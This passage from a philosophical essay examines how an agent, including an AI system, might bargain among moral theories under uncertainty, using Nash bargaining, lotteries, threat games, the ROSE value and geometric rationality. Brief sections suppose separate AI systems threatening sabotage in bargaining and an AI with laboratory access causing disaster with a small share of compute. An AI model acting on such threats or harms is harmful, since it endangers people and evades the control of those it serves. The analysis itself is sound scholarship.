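In the last row, anti-natalism stops spending its 10% of the budget on contraception, and in return total utilitarianism moves about 12% of the budget from fertility to nets.

### Mining Safari and Trolley

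In many choices, an agent has nothing it can divide. In Mining Safari, a flood has trapped ten giraffes in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B. The agent can block one shaft and save the animals in it, or block neither and save some of each. If it divides its bricks between the shafts, every animal dies. The agent is evenly split between Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

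| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose giving each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that theory. The winning theory decides what the agent does. Without a contract, the expected value is (10 + 20)/2 = 15 on Singer's view and (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 on Kagan's. Before the draw, however, the theories can agree to block neither shaft whichever wins, which is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's. The agent therefore blocks neither. In the paper's story, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive in that case, so the values should be 18 and 9, which makes the agreement more attractive.

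In Trolley, the agent can stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man, George, into its path. The agent has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. No compromise is available, so the agent pushes George with probability 0.1. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The objection is that a random draw should not make it appropriate to kill someone when the agent is 90% sure that doing so is wrong. The policy looks even worse for a widely used AI system. If the system faced this choice a thousand times, it would kill about a hundred people despite being 90% sure that each killing was wrong.

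Their second method is the pretended lottery that Newberry and Ord use in their parliament, in which the agent takes the most likely option instead of drawing one at random. George lives, and the verdict in Mining Safari stays the same. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that a decision rule is meant to recommend a definite action, which a lottery doesn't do. As in the parliament, though, the less credible theory gets nothing when no compromise is available.

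Lloyd's version holds a separate lottery for each indivisible unit. If an agent with 60% credence in one theory has a hundred equal grants to award, that theory will usually control between about 55 and 65 of them. As the units get smaller, the result approaches a proportional split. A single large choice depends on one draw, so nothing averages out, although a theory can trade a promise about a different choice for another theory's lottery ticket. Plant suggests that a utilitarian theory might give up a meat dish in exchange for more charity work later. How much the theories can exchange depends on which choices they bargain over together, and Kaczmarek and colleagues would include every plan the agent can decide on now.

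### Whether credence should mean ownership

Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the proportional split in Torn Up, and they derive when an agent should depart from it. Lloyd calls a share proportional to an agent's credence in a theory that theory's "fair share", by analogy with a just distribution of property. The analogy is weak, because people can have claims to property and it is hard to see how a moral theory could. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead use credence as bargaining power, and do not assume that theories own anything.

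A better argument for proportional shares comes from the problem of counting theories. Suppose a theory's share depends only on its credence, and the shares add up to the whole budget. If Sophie divides a theory with 60% credence into two versions of 30% that agree, their combined share should equal the original share. Only proportional shares meet this condition, because a hundred theories with 1% credence must each own a hundredth of the budget, and a theory with 60% must own as much as sixty of them.

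The result of the trading stage, however, depends on how a theory is divided into versions. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash rule, in which every theory's gain counts equally, and say that the difference from the weighted rule is unimportant for their purposes. Suppose Jane's total utilitarianism in Procreation consists of ten versions with 5% credence each that all value her gift in the same way. The disagreement point is still (0, 0), but the product now contains u₁ ten times and u₂ once. The rule moves 17% of her money from nets to fertility, although her overall credence in total utilitarianism is the same. Using credences as exponents would prevent this, but credence would then count twice, once in the shares and again in the division of the gains, as it does with the random dictator point.

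Lloyd replaces the Nash rule in order to include theories that can't supply the numbers it needs. He considers only efficient outcomes that leave no theory worse off than at the disagreement point. A theory's satisfaction with an outcome is the fraction of these outcomes that it ranks no higher than that one, and the agent picks the outcome that makes the least satisfied theory as satisfied as possible. If three theories rank three such outcomes X-Y-Z, Z-Y-X and Y-X-Z, the agent picks Y, because no theory ranks it last. The rule needs only rankings, but the agent's choice could change if it counted slight variations of one outcome as separate outcomes.

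The disagreement point is not always well defined either. Suppose two theories each own $50, and both rank a $50 emergency appeal above their own favorite causes. Each would fund the appeal if the other did not, but would prefer the other to pay. If they fail to agree and each spends its own share, there are two possible outcomes, because either theory could be the one that funds the appeal. The theory that would not have to pay has the stronger bargaining position, so the model needs a further rule to choose between the two outcomes.

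### What an AI agent would have to divide

Lloyd's agents divide their working time as well as their money. He imagines Kathleen, who is planning her career and her donations. One of her theories values climate research most, and the other values donations to global health most. Each begins with a share of her money and working hours. The health theory can sell some of its hours to the climate theory, so that Kathleen does more research and gives more of her earnings to health charities. If she is in debt, each theory begins with a share of the debt.

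An AI agent might divide a budget, computing time or the attention of many copies of itself in the same way. This suits an agent that manages a charitable fund but suits an assistant poorly, because the money and work usually belong to someone else. A system with 5% credence in a theory its user rejects should not spend 5% of the user's budget on that theory. Many of an AI system's decisions, such as whether to reveal a secret or refuse a request, also can't be divided, so the lottery and its difficulties would come up often.

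When a theory's share of resources depends on the agent's credence in it, the theory also has an interest in what the agent learns. Plant worries that a theory which expects to lose credence would oppose further study of ethics. In Lloyd's model, each theory is certain that it is true and so expects any good inquiry to support it. He imagines an agent with 100 units to spend and its credence split evenly between two theories. Each theory values a compromise at 900 and having all the units for its own favorite at 1,000. Both are willing to consult an infallible oracle at any price below 100, which is also the most the agent would pay under MEC. The model therefore doesn't discourage learning, but only because at least one of the theories is wrong about what the oracle will say.

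A small share of resources can also be enough to do great harm. An AI system with access to a laboratory might be able to cause a disaster with one percent of its computing time, whereas one percent of a donor's money buys about one percent of the good that all of it could buy.

### Harm as leverage

Suppose the best available agreements satisfy u₁ + u₂ = 10, and each theory would get 2 by acting alone. The unweighted Nash rule divides the remaining 6 equally, for a result of (5, 5). Now suppose that Theory 2's independent spending would harm Theory 1 and reduce its fallback to −2. The disagreement point is then (−2, 2), which leaves 10 to divide equally, and the result is (3, 7). Theory 2 gains 2 because its independent spending would harm Theory 1, even though Theory 2 is no more credible than before and would do no better on its own. If that spending reduced Theory 1's fallback to −8,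 Theory 2 would get all 10.

In another of Lloyd's cases, a theory has this advantage without making a threat. An agent with equal credence in two theories must spend 100 units now and has a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later. If the second 100 arrives, Theory 2 would spend its half on a good whose value per unit is 1 to Theory 2 and −16 to Theory 1. Theory 1's later purchase would have a value of −6 per unit to Theory 2. In Lloyd's solution, Theory 1 spends its entire first share on what Theory 2 wants, and in return Theory 2 promises to buy only about 25 units of the harmful good instead of 50. This raises Theory 1's expected value from 0 to 36 and Theory 2's from 100 to 115. Lloyd compares the contract to insurance. It also resembles protection money, although Theory 2 sincerely wants the harmful good.

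We could try to remove this leverage by calculating each theory's fallback as if the other theory's share were idle, but then the theories in Procreation would never agree on nets. Each would have a fallback of 5, and no use of Jane's money is worth 5 to both. They compromise on nets only because each would otherwise undo the other's work, so a designer who wants theories to resolve such conflicts by trading has to let some harm count in the disagreement point.

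### Threats made on purpose

In the marketplace model, each theory's fallback is the action it ranks highest, so it can't choose a worse one to threaten the others. People can make such threats, and Nash extended his theory to cover them in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each party first announces what it will do if the talks fail, choosing this threat for its effect on the settlement. The announced actions determine the disagreement point, and the ordinary Nash rule then determines the settlement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a 2023 paper on cooperation between distant agents, notes that Nash proved this game has exactly one solution for two players.

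When the agreements lie on u₁ + u₂ = 10 and the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), the settlement is

u₁ = (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2 and u₂ = (10 + d₂ − d₁)/2

Each party therefore does best by making its own fallback as high as possible relative to the other's. Suppose each would get 2 by pursuing its own cause, and sabotage would lower the saboteur's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 4.

| Party 1's plan | Party 2's plan | Disagreement point | Settlement |
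|---|---|---|---|
| Own cause | Own cause | (2, 2) | (5, 5) |
| Own cause | Sabotage | (−2, 1) | (3.5, 6.5) |
| Sabotage | Own cause | (1, −2) | (6.5, 3.5) |
| Sabotage | Sabotage | (−3, −3) | (5, 5) |

Each party does better by threatening sabotage, whatever the other does, so both threaten it. They end up with the same settlement as if neither had, but a breakdown would now be much worse.

Unequal threats change the settlement. If only Party 2 can commit sabotage, and doing so would reduce Party 1's payoff by 10, the disagreement point is (−8, 1) and the settlement is (0.5, 9.5). Party 1 gets less than the 2 it would have got if both had pursued their own causes without negotiating. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* makes the general point that Nash's solution can leave a player worse off than an equilibrium without any bargaining.

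The solution also requires the parties to carry out threats that fail, even when doing so hurts them. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, develop a suggestion of Nash's to give the solution a firmer basis. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) describes Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman's extension of the solution to many players, in which a group's worth depends partly on how much the remaining players could threaten it.

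The designer of a single agent can forbid such threats, as Bostrom wanted to do in the parliament, because the delegates exist only in the agent's calculations. A ban is harder to enforce if separate AI systems represent the theories and can make their own commitments.

### Solutions that resist threats

Some bargaining rules reduce the reward for making threats. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining among several parties, some of whom could break away together. Their solution requires the settlement to give a breakaway group at least what it could get by leaving, but doesn't subtract that amount when measuring gains. For example, suppose three parties divide 12 equally, and two of them could get 3 each by leaving. Those two already get 4 each, so being able to leave gains them nothing extra.

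The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, works on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the parties' strategies that benefit everyone whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AI systems that both threaten sabotage might agree in advance that a breakdown will lead to payoffs of (2, 2) instead of (−3, −3). Their settlement would still be (5, 5), but a breakdown would do them less harm. Such agreements are designed to leave bargaining power unchanged, so they would do little for a single agent with several moral theories, because the threats between its theories are imaginary and do damage only by distorting the settlement.

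The ROSE value does aim to change the settlement. LessWrong's *values handshakes* page lists it as a September 2022 post by a writer using the name Diffractor. The ROSE value is a response to the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, a solution for parties who can pay each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an earlier post in the series, explains that each side in the CoCo value maximises its own utility minus the other side's. This is the same incentive as in Nash's threat game, so a side that can make a stronger threat gets a better settlement.

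The ROSE value is easiest to follow when one party acts and the other can only pay. Suppose Party 2 can choose its own cause, worth (2, 2), a joint project worth (9, 1), or sabotage worth (−8, 1). Under the CoCo value, Party 2 threatens sabotage and the settlement is (0.5, 9.5). Under the ROSE value, Party 1 assumes that Party 2 would otherwise do what is best for itself and pursue its own cause. Party 1 therefore pays just enough to raise Party 2's payoff from the joint project to 2, and the settlement is (8, 2). Removing the sabotage option would change the CoCo settlement to (5, 5) but leave the ROSE settlement the same. When both parties can act, the ROSE value averages the results of letting each one commit first.

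Diffractor proved that in this one-sided case, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions, including resistance to threats. The general two-party version has less support and protects only against threats that the threatening party has no wish to carry out. Suppose an action would benefit Party 2 by 10 and harm Party 1 by 100. Party 1 then has to compensate Party 2 by about 10 to prevent it, but not by the much larger amount that Party 2 could extract under Nash's solution.

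Moral theories would mostly bargain in this second way, since anti-natalism really does favor contraception and is not using it as a threat. The ROSE value would limit how much such a theory could demand for holding back. But in its basic form it requires a currency that lets the parties transfer utility to each other at a fixed rate. Theories that own shares of a budget can pay each other in dollars, but a dollar has no common value across theories without an intertheoretic comparison. Diffractor's extension does not need a common currency, but it can give several solutions, and the theories would then have to bargain over which one to use.

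## Whether a bargained decision stays stable over time

A rule that handles each decision sensibly can still handle a series of them badly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is far better than supporting the homeless. Under common-sense morality, killing one is much worse than letting two die, and supporting the homeless is a slightly better use of the money. The table gives the choiceworthiness of each combination, with the utilitarian value first.

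| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Suppose Jenny bargains over each choice separately, using the Nash rule with the anti-utopia point. The theories disagree about both choices, so she tosses a fair coin for each. All four combinations are equally likely, and their average value is 0 on each theory. One time in four she kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which scores 18 points lower on both theories than letting two die and reducing extinction risk.

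If she bargains over both choices together, the anti-utopia point of the Pareto frontier is (−10, −10). Letting two die and reducing extinction risk is worth 9 on each theory, a gain of 19 over that point. The product of the two gains is 361, and no lottery gives a higher product, so she chooses that combination for certain. She thereby follows each theory on the choice that is more important by that theory's standards. With these numbers, she would make the same choice at any credence in utilitarianism from 5% to 95%.

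The verdict changes depending on whether the agent bargains over its choices one at a time or together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. They regard a model containing every choice the agent will ever face as the most fundamental one, but nobody can use it. A practical rule therefore has to give much the same answer for many smaller descriptions of the same situation. The Nash rule doesn't do this, but MEC with a fixed exchange rate does, as long as the theories agree that the choices are independent. In the table, letting two die loses 1 point on one theory and gains 19 on the other, whether or not Jenny is also thinking about the money.

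This was one of their reasons for tentatively preferring normalised MEC in 2019. But Kaczmarek and colleagues report that Lloyd, in an unpublished manuscript, finds a small-worlds problem in normalised MEC too. Jenny's case supports him. If she equalises the theories' ranges for each choice separately, "slightly better" and "much worse" become the same size, and both choices are ties. With 51% credence in utilitarianism, she would then kill one person and reduce extinction risk, which scores (10, −10). If she equalises the ranges over the four combinations of choices, she lets two die instead.

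### How much to bargain over at once

The moral parliament has a similar difficulty, which Newberry and Ord present as a dilemma. If the delegates vote on narrow questions one at a time, they can't concede an issue they consider minor in return for one they consider important. Suppose three theories each have a third of the seats, and the parliament considers three motions in separate sessions. Each motion is worth 1 to two of the theories and −5 to the third, with a different theory losing each time. Every motion passes by two to one, and every theory ends up with 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. Rejecting all three would have left each theory at 0.

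The problem shrinks as the agent combines more decisions, but it disappears only if the parliament settles all of the agent's lifetime decisions at once, which is intractable. Ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations and forty have more than a trillion, even without accounting for chance events.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think there is a principled place to stop. A rule for acting under moral uncertainty is meant to help someone decide what to do, so the options should be the plans that person can decide on at the time. They call this decisionism and credit the idea to Brian Hedden. Almost nobody can now decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, unless they know they are about to die. But almost anyone in Jenny's position could decide on one of the four combinations. She should therefore bargain over both choices together, and so let two die and reduce extinction risk. Kaczmarek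 and colleagues admit that the details depend on what it takes to be able to decide on something, and say they are "cautiously optimistic".

Decisionism makes the right choice depend on how far ahead the agent can plan. This matters little among people, whose abilities are fairly similar, but AI systems could differ enormously. Suppose a system has 98% credence in Theory 1 and 2% in Theory 2, and will face a hundred decisions on which the theories disagree. Under Theory 1, the stakes of each decision are 1. Under Theory 2, the stakes are 100 for one decision and 0.01 for each of the others. If the system can plan for only one decision at a time, there is a 2% chance that Theory 2 will determine the decision with stakes of 100. If it can plan for all hundred together, the Nash rule assigns that decision to Theory 2 for certain and the other 99 to Theory 1.

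The second result is the kind of trade Bostrom hoped a parliament would make. But an upgrade that improved only the system's planning would change how it acts in a decision that matters greatly according to one of its theories, even though its credences and values stayed the same. Developers who tested it on single decisions would learn little about how it would act when planning many at once.

Planning further ahead also means relying more on forecasts. Suppose Jenny has to choose now between killing one and letting two die, and she might control the $1 million later. With the table's numbers, she is certain to let two die if her chance of ever controlling the money is at least 1 in 19 (about 5%), but she tosses a coin if there is no chance. So a rather speculative forecast about a charitable budget can decide whether she risks killing someone, and if the money never arrives, the utilitarian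 theory gets nothing in return for its concession.

At least under the Nash rule, a machine can do the arithmetic more easily than Newberry and Ord's dilemma suggests. When the choices are independent and lotteries are available, the logarithm of the Nash product has a single peak, and a computer can find it for thousands of choices. It is much harder to predict which choices will arise and how much each theory will value them.

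### Keeping to the plan

Even after choosing the right scope, Jenny still has to carry out the plan. Suppose she lets the two die and then turns to the money. Only two outcomes are still possible, (9, 9) and (−10, 10). If she applies the Nash rule again with a new anti-utopia point, she tosses a coin between them. Her first choice followed the common-sense theory, and her second now has an even chance of doing the same, so the expected result is (−0.5, 9.5). If she had dealt with the money first, the expected result would have favored the utilitarian theory instead, at (9.5, −0.5). A utilitarian delegate who foresaw this would refuse to concede first.

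In this case, Jenny can solve the problem by keeping the original disagreement point of (−10, −10) and judging each remaining option by the value of the whole course of action, including what she has already done. The outcome worth (9, 9) still has the largest product, so she keeps to the plan. This follows from independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Nash rule satisfies as long as the disagreement point stays fixed. However, Jenny has to remember the original point, and she can't rely on this solution once chance or new evidence is involved.

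### Learning more about ethics

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an agent with equal credence in two theories who is about to read a new philosophical argument. The argument will raise the agent's credence in one of the theories to 60%, but the agent doesn't yet know which. The agent will then face one of two choices.

| What the argument favors | Going up | Going down |
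|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Theory 2 | (1, 5) | (4, 4) |

Someone who follows the more credible theory goes up in both cases. If Theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument favors it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 in expectation. By symmetry, it is also worth 3.4 if Theory 2 is true. Going down in both cases is worth 4 on either theory, so the agent follows the worse plan whichever theory is correct.

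Gustafsson shows that several other rules fail in the same way, including the Borda count and MEC with the ranges or variances equalised over the available options. The stakes in this example depend on what the argument turns out to support, which may seem artificial, so he also gives a longer version in which a separate chance event determines the stakes. These rules still lead to a plan worth 5.3 on both theories when one worth 6 is available.

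He does not test the Nash rule, but it fails here as well. An agent that reads the argument and then bargains from the anti-utopia point goes up with probability 0.6. Its expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 if the argument favored the true theory, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 if it favored the false one. The average, weighted 60 to 40, is 3.64, which is better than 3.4 but still below 4. An agent that took the lottery's most likely option instead of drawing at random would average 3.4.

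The agent could avoid this by bargaining over complete plans before reading the argument. The Nash rule then selects going down in both cases. But sticking to a plan made at the start, which philosophers call resolute choice, has two problems that Gustafsson considers serious. The agent has to act as if it had not learned the new moral evidence, which hardly seems conscientious. It also has to treat one moment as special, because it keeps judging its options by what it believed then. He adds that whether an option is appropriate should not depend on options the agent can no longer reach, and resolute choice violates this condition too.

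MEC satisfies all of these requirements if the agent never changes the exchange rate between its theories. Gustafsson suspects that any such rate is arbitrary. Even if all moral theories used one universal scale, no argument for utilitarianism would favor it over a version on which everything matters twice as much. He concludes that MEC might still be the best approach, because even an arbitrary exchange rate keeps an agent's choices consistent. The alternative he mentions is that rationality requires certainty about morality, which would be hard to achieve.

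An agent can run into the same trouble without learning anything about ethics. Suppose it has equal credence in two theories, the disagreement point is fixed at (0, 0), and a fair coin will determine its options. After heads, the agent will choose between (4, 4) and (10, 1), and after tails, between (4, 4) and (1, 10). If it bargains after heads, the Nash rule selects a lottery with a one-third chance of (10, 1), which is worth (6, 3). After tails, it selects the mirror image, worth (3, 6). Averaged over the coin toss, bargaining is worth 4.5 on each theory. A plan of taking (10, 1) after heads and (1, 10) after tails would be worth 5.5 on each. The Nash rule therefore compromises too much here, rather than too little as in Gustafsson's example.

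The Nash bargaining rule has the same form as one version of prioritarianism, a view about how to distribute welfare. This version adjusts each person's expected welfare in favor of the worse-off, then adds up the results. The Nash rule treats theories similarly by adding the logarithms of their expected gains. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that this version of prioritarianism prescribes sequences of choices that lower everyone's expected welfare.

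### A lottery that beats both of its prizes

The independence axiom of expected utility theory concerns lotteries that share a prize. Suppose an agent prefers L to M. It should then also prefer a ticket that gives L with probability p and otherwise N to a ticket that gives M with probability p and otherwise N. The two tickets differ only in whether they offer L or M, so adding N to both should not reverse the preference. (This axiom has nothing to do with independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Nash rule satisfies.)

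Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the Nash rule violates the axiom because it can rank a coin toss between two tied options above both of them. Suppose A is worth (3, 1) and B is worth (1, 3), with equal credences and the disagreement point at (0, 0). Each option has a product of 3, but a coin toss between them is worth (2, 2), for a product of 4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from MEC has to break some axiom of expected utility theory.

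Tossing a coin to choose between A and B causes a practical problem under the Nash rule. Suppose the coin lands on A. If the agent has not yet acted, A, B and another toss are all still available, and its credences have not changed. The Nash rule therefore selects the coin toss again. The same is true if the coin lands on B, so an agent that keeps following the rule never acts on the result.

Someone could exploit this by charging for each toss. An agent holding A would give up to 0.27 on each theory for another toss, because (2 − 0.27)² is about 3. Suppose the fee is 0.2 and the agent never anticipates the next offer. After five tosses, its expected value falls from 2 to 1 on each theory.

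### Ways to stop tossing

The agent could commit itself before the coin lands, for instance by connecting the coin to a device that carries out the result. For a single quick action, the designer of an AI system could leave it no time to reconsider. But during a project that takes months, the system has many chances to reconsider, and each time it has to ignore what its own rule recommends. Doing so is again resolute choice, with the drawbacks that Gustafsson describes. If the system learns something after the draw that makes the winning theory much less credible, it must either act on an outdated lottery or break the commitment.

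An agent could make a more drastic commitment by drawing a theory at random and building a successor that follows only that theory. The successor has nothing to bargain over, so it has no reason to draw again. But it has no moral uncertainty either, and it would ignore later evidence that its theory is wrong.

The agent could instead remember its past tosses. If the coin landed on A, Theory 2 has already had the chance that the bargain gave it. People usually think about fair lotteries this way, since someone who loses a coin toss can't usually demand another. But two agents with the same options and credences may then have to act differently because one of them tossed a coin yesterday. An AI system that loses its records, or runs as many copies with separate memories, might repeat the lottery without knowing it. The agent also needs a rule for when an old toss expires. If Theory 2 won a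 toss when the agent's credence in Theory 1 was 60%, and that credence is now 90%, it is unclear whether the result should still stand.

The third remedy is to take the most likely option without holding a lottery, as Newberry and Ord do and as Kaczmarek and colleagues allow, so there is no result to reconsider. But this leaves minorities unprotected, and small changes in credence can have large effects. An agent whose credence in Theory 1 drifts from 51% to 49% halfway through a project would abandon it, whereas under a lottery the chance of choosing the project would fall by only two percentage points. Ties also cause a problem, because Kaczmarek and colleagues treat all tied options as permissible. If Jenny considers her two choices separately, she is permitted to kill one person and support the homeless, with payoffs of (−9, −9).

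Finally, the agent could change the formula so that it never ranks a lottery above both of its prizes. The Nash rule first averages over chance within each theory and then takes logarithms. If the agent instead takes logarithms of the final outcomes and then averages, a coin toss between two tied options is exactly as good as either option, and the independence axiom holds. But then the agent can choose an option that every theory ranks below an available alternative. Offered a sure (4, 4) or a coin toss between (10, 1) and (1, 10), it chooses (4, 4) because 4 × 4 is more than 10 × 1, even though the toss is worth 5.5 on each theory. Gustafsson notes that prioritarians who apply their adjustment to final outcomes face the same objection.

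### Geometric rationality

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom outright. In a series of posts from 2022, he developed an account of choice that he calls geometric rationality. It relies on the geometric expectation, in which each value carries its probability as an exponent and the results are multiplied:

x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

If 1 and 9 are equally likely, their ordinary average is 5 and their geometric expectation is 3. If 0 has any positive probability, the geometric expectation is 0, so it strongly favors outcomes that give everyone something.

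A geometrically rational agent has several utility functions, each with a probability. To evaluate a lottery, it takes the ordinary average of each utility function over the possible outcomes, and then the geometric expectation of those averages. This is the weighted Nash formula if the utility functions are moral theories, the probabilities are credences, and each theory's zero is its disagreement point. An agent with only one utility function is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a post from December 2025, rebuilds the geometrically rational agent from simpler parts for readers who found the original series hard to follow.

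Garrabrant's agent breaks the independence axiom because it uses the ordinary average for chance and the geometric average for disagreement between its utility functions. Geometric averaging alone does not break the axiom. A gambler who maximises the geometric expectation of their wealth also maximises its expected logarithm, which expected utility theory allows.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice considers it about as good as Boston. They agree to move to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but the following ones fit his story,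 with equal weights and the disagreement point at zero.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| California | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.2 | 36.1 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 8.8 | 35.2 |

Adding an 80% chance of California to both cities reverses the couple's preference between them, which the axiom forbids. Garrabrant thinks their reasoning is sound, because Bob benefits so much from the chance of California that it is fair for Alice to get the city she prefers in the remaining cases.

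The usual argument against such preferences is that someone can exploit them. Once the couple learn that there is no job offer, a stranger could offer them a switch to Boston for a penny. If they compared the two cities afresh, they would accept, paying to undo their own plan. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they still follow the policy that was best at the start and don't treat the California possibility as irrelevant just because it failed to happen. He calls this being updateless. It also stops the repeated tossing, since an agent that follows its original policy acts on the first result.

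He extends this to cases where people made no plan. If the couple had never discussed what to do without the job, they could ask which policy they would have chosen and follow it. He thinks an individual can reasonably treat their own conflicting preferences the same way.

One objection from readers of the posts is that the example doesn't need a new theory of rationality. If "Atlanta after losing the job offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" count as different outcomes, the couple can have a single utility function that values them differently without breaking any axiom. This is formally correct, but an agent that can freely redescribe outcomes can make almost any behavior satisfy expected utility theory.

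Other readers pointed out that the couple could do better with insurance. Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they end up in Boston, and both might prefer that to the original deal. Garrabrant agrees that people who can freely transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the total. He chose a large decision about where to live because adequate compensation might be impossible. The same problem often arises between moral theories, since they lack a common currency.

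Being updateless is a form of resolute choice, so Gustafsson's question about which moment should count as the start applies here. It is harder to answer if the agent follows plans it never made but would have made, because the agent then has to decide how much of its present knowledge to set aside. An AI system might treat its last instruction, the beginning of its deployment or some point before training as the start, and each could lead to a different decision.

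Moral theories also differ from spouses in a way that weakens the analogy. Bob really had an 80% chance of a much better life, and he can accept that he was unlucky. But if a moral theory is true and the agent acts against it, nobody is helped by the good the agent would have done had a coin landed differently. Garrabrant's defender can answer that the policy was better in expectation according to every theory when the agent adopted it. That is a good reason to adopt the policy, but it doesn't show that the agent should still follow it after learning how the coin landed.

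A further objection draws on a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory and respects every preference its members share, the ranking must come from a weighted sum of their utilities. Some critics infer that Alice and Bob have a procedure for making decisions but no joint preferences. Garrabrant asked in reply why a single person with conflicting desires should count as having preferences if a couple does not. The theorem also suggests combining the two approaches by having the agent bargain once over the weights and then keep them fixed.

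## Turning a bargain into fixed weights for an AI that serves several parties

Once the parties reach any efficient compromise, the agent can turn it into fixed weights and maximise the weighted sum of their utilities from then on. This works because the set of outcomes has no dents when lotteries are available. At any point on the Pareto frontier, we can therefore draw a straight line that touches the set and has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives a weight for each party, and no available outcome has a higher weighted sum than the point where the line touches.

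### Weights from the Nash settlement

For the Nash rule, the weight of party i is

pᵢ/(uᵢ − dᵢ)

where uᵢ is what the party gets in the settlement. This is the rate at which the logarithm of the Nash product rises with that party's utility. No available outcome has a higher weighted sum than the settlement, because mixing in a small chance of such an outcome would raise the Nash product, as in the proof of Nash's result.

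In the pie example used to compare Nash with Kalai-Smorodinsky, one party values a share x at x, the other values the rest at √(1 − x), and the Nash settlement gives them utilities of 0.667 and 0.577. With equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the weights are proportional to 1/0.667 = 1.5 and 1/0.577 = 1.73. The weighted sum 1.5x + 1.73√(1 − x) peaks where 1.5 = 1.73/(2√(1 − x)), so √(1 − x) = 0.577 and x = 0.667, which is the Nash settlement again. The Kalai-Smorodinsky settlement also maximizes a weighted sum, but its weights are in a ratio of 0.81 to 1 instead of 0.87 to 1.

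If the parties are moral theories, maximising this sum is MEC with the exchange rate between theories taken from the bargain. Multiplying a theory's scale by 1,000 divides its weight by 1,000, so the agent still doesn't need an independent way to compare the theories' scales.

### What the agent gains and loses

Fixed weights make later choices consistent. Jenny bargained over a killing and a $1 million donation together and settled on (9, 9), a gain of 19 on each theory, so her weights are equal. Once she has let the two people die, she compares (9, 9), which sums to 18, with (−10, 10), which sums to 0, and carries out the plan. She doesn't have to remember the disagreement point. She also no longer has a reason to toss coins, because a lottery never has a higher weighted sum than its better prize. Fixed weights also remove the small-worlds problem for choices that the theories regard as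 independent.

The agent can keep learning about ethics if it records the exchange rates, 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ), separately from its credences. Before reading a philosophical argument, Gustafsson's agent would settle on the plan worth (4, 4), which makes the rates equal. Suppose the argument then raises its credence in Theory 1 to 60%. Going up scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and going down scores 4, so the agent goes down, as it should, while still taking the argument into account. Gustafsson suspected that any fixed exchange rate would be arbitrary. A bargain gives a reason for choosing one, although the choice still depends on the disagreement point. In the pie example, raising the second party's disagreement value from 0 to 0.4 changes the ratio of the weights from 0.87 to 0.69, and the agent would apply that ratio to every later decision.

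The drawback of fixed weights is that nobody can renegotiate. Suppose an agent with the pie's weights later faces a hundred choices between (1, 0) and (0, 0.8). The first option always scores higher, 1.5 to 1.39, so the second theory gets nothing. A new Nash bargain over the same choices would give each theory its preferred option in fifty of them. Fanaticism can also return, because even if the agent's credence in the second theory falls to 1%, that theory still determines any choice in which it has more than about 86 units at stake for each unit the first theory has.

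### Ties on straight stretches

When the frontier is straight, the weights alone don't determine the settlement. Suppose option A is worth (1, 0) and option B is worth (0, 1), with 80% credence in Theory 1, 20% in Theory 2, and a disagreement point of (0, 0). The Nash settlement is (0.8, 0.2), which is an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B. Each theory's weight is its credence divided by its gain, so both weights equal 1 and every lottery between A and B has the same weighted sum. The agent therefore has to store the lottery along with the weights.

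Separate exchange rates behave worse here. They are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5. If credence in Theory 1 falls to 79%, A scores 0.79 × 1.25 = 0.99 and B scores 0.21 × 5 = 1.05. The agent now chooses B for certain, although it still thinks Theory 1 is almost four times as likely.

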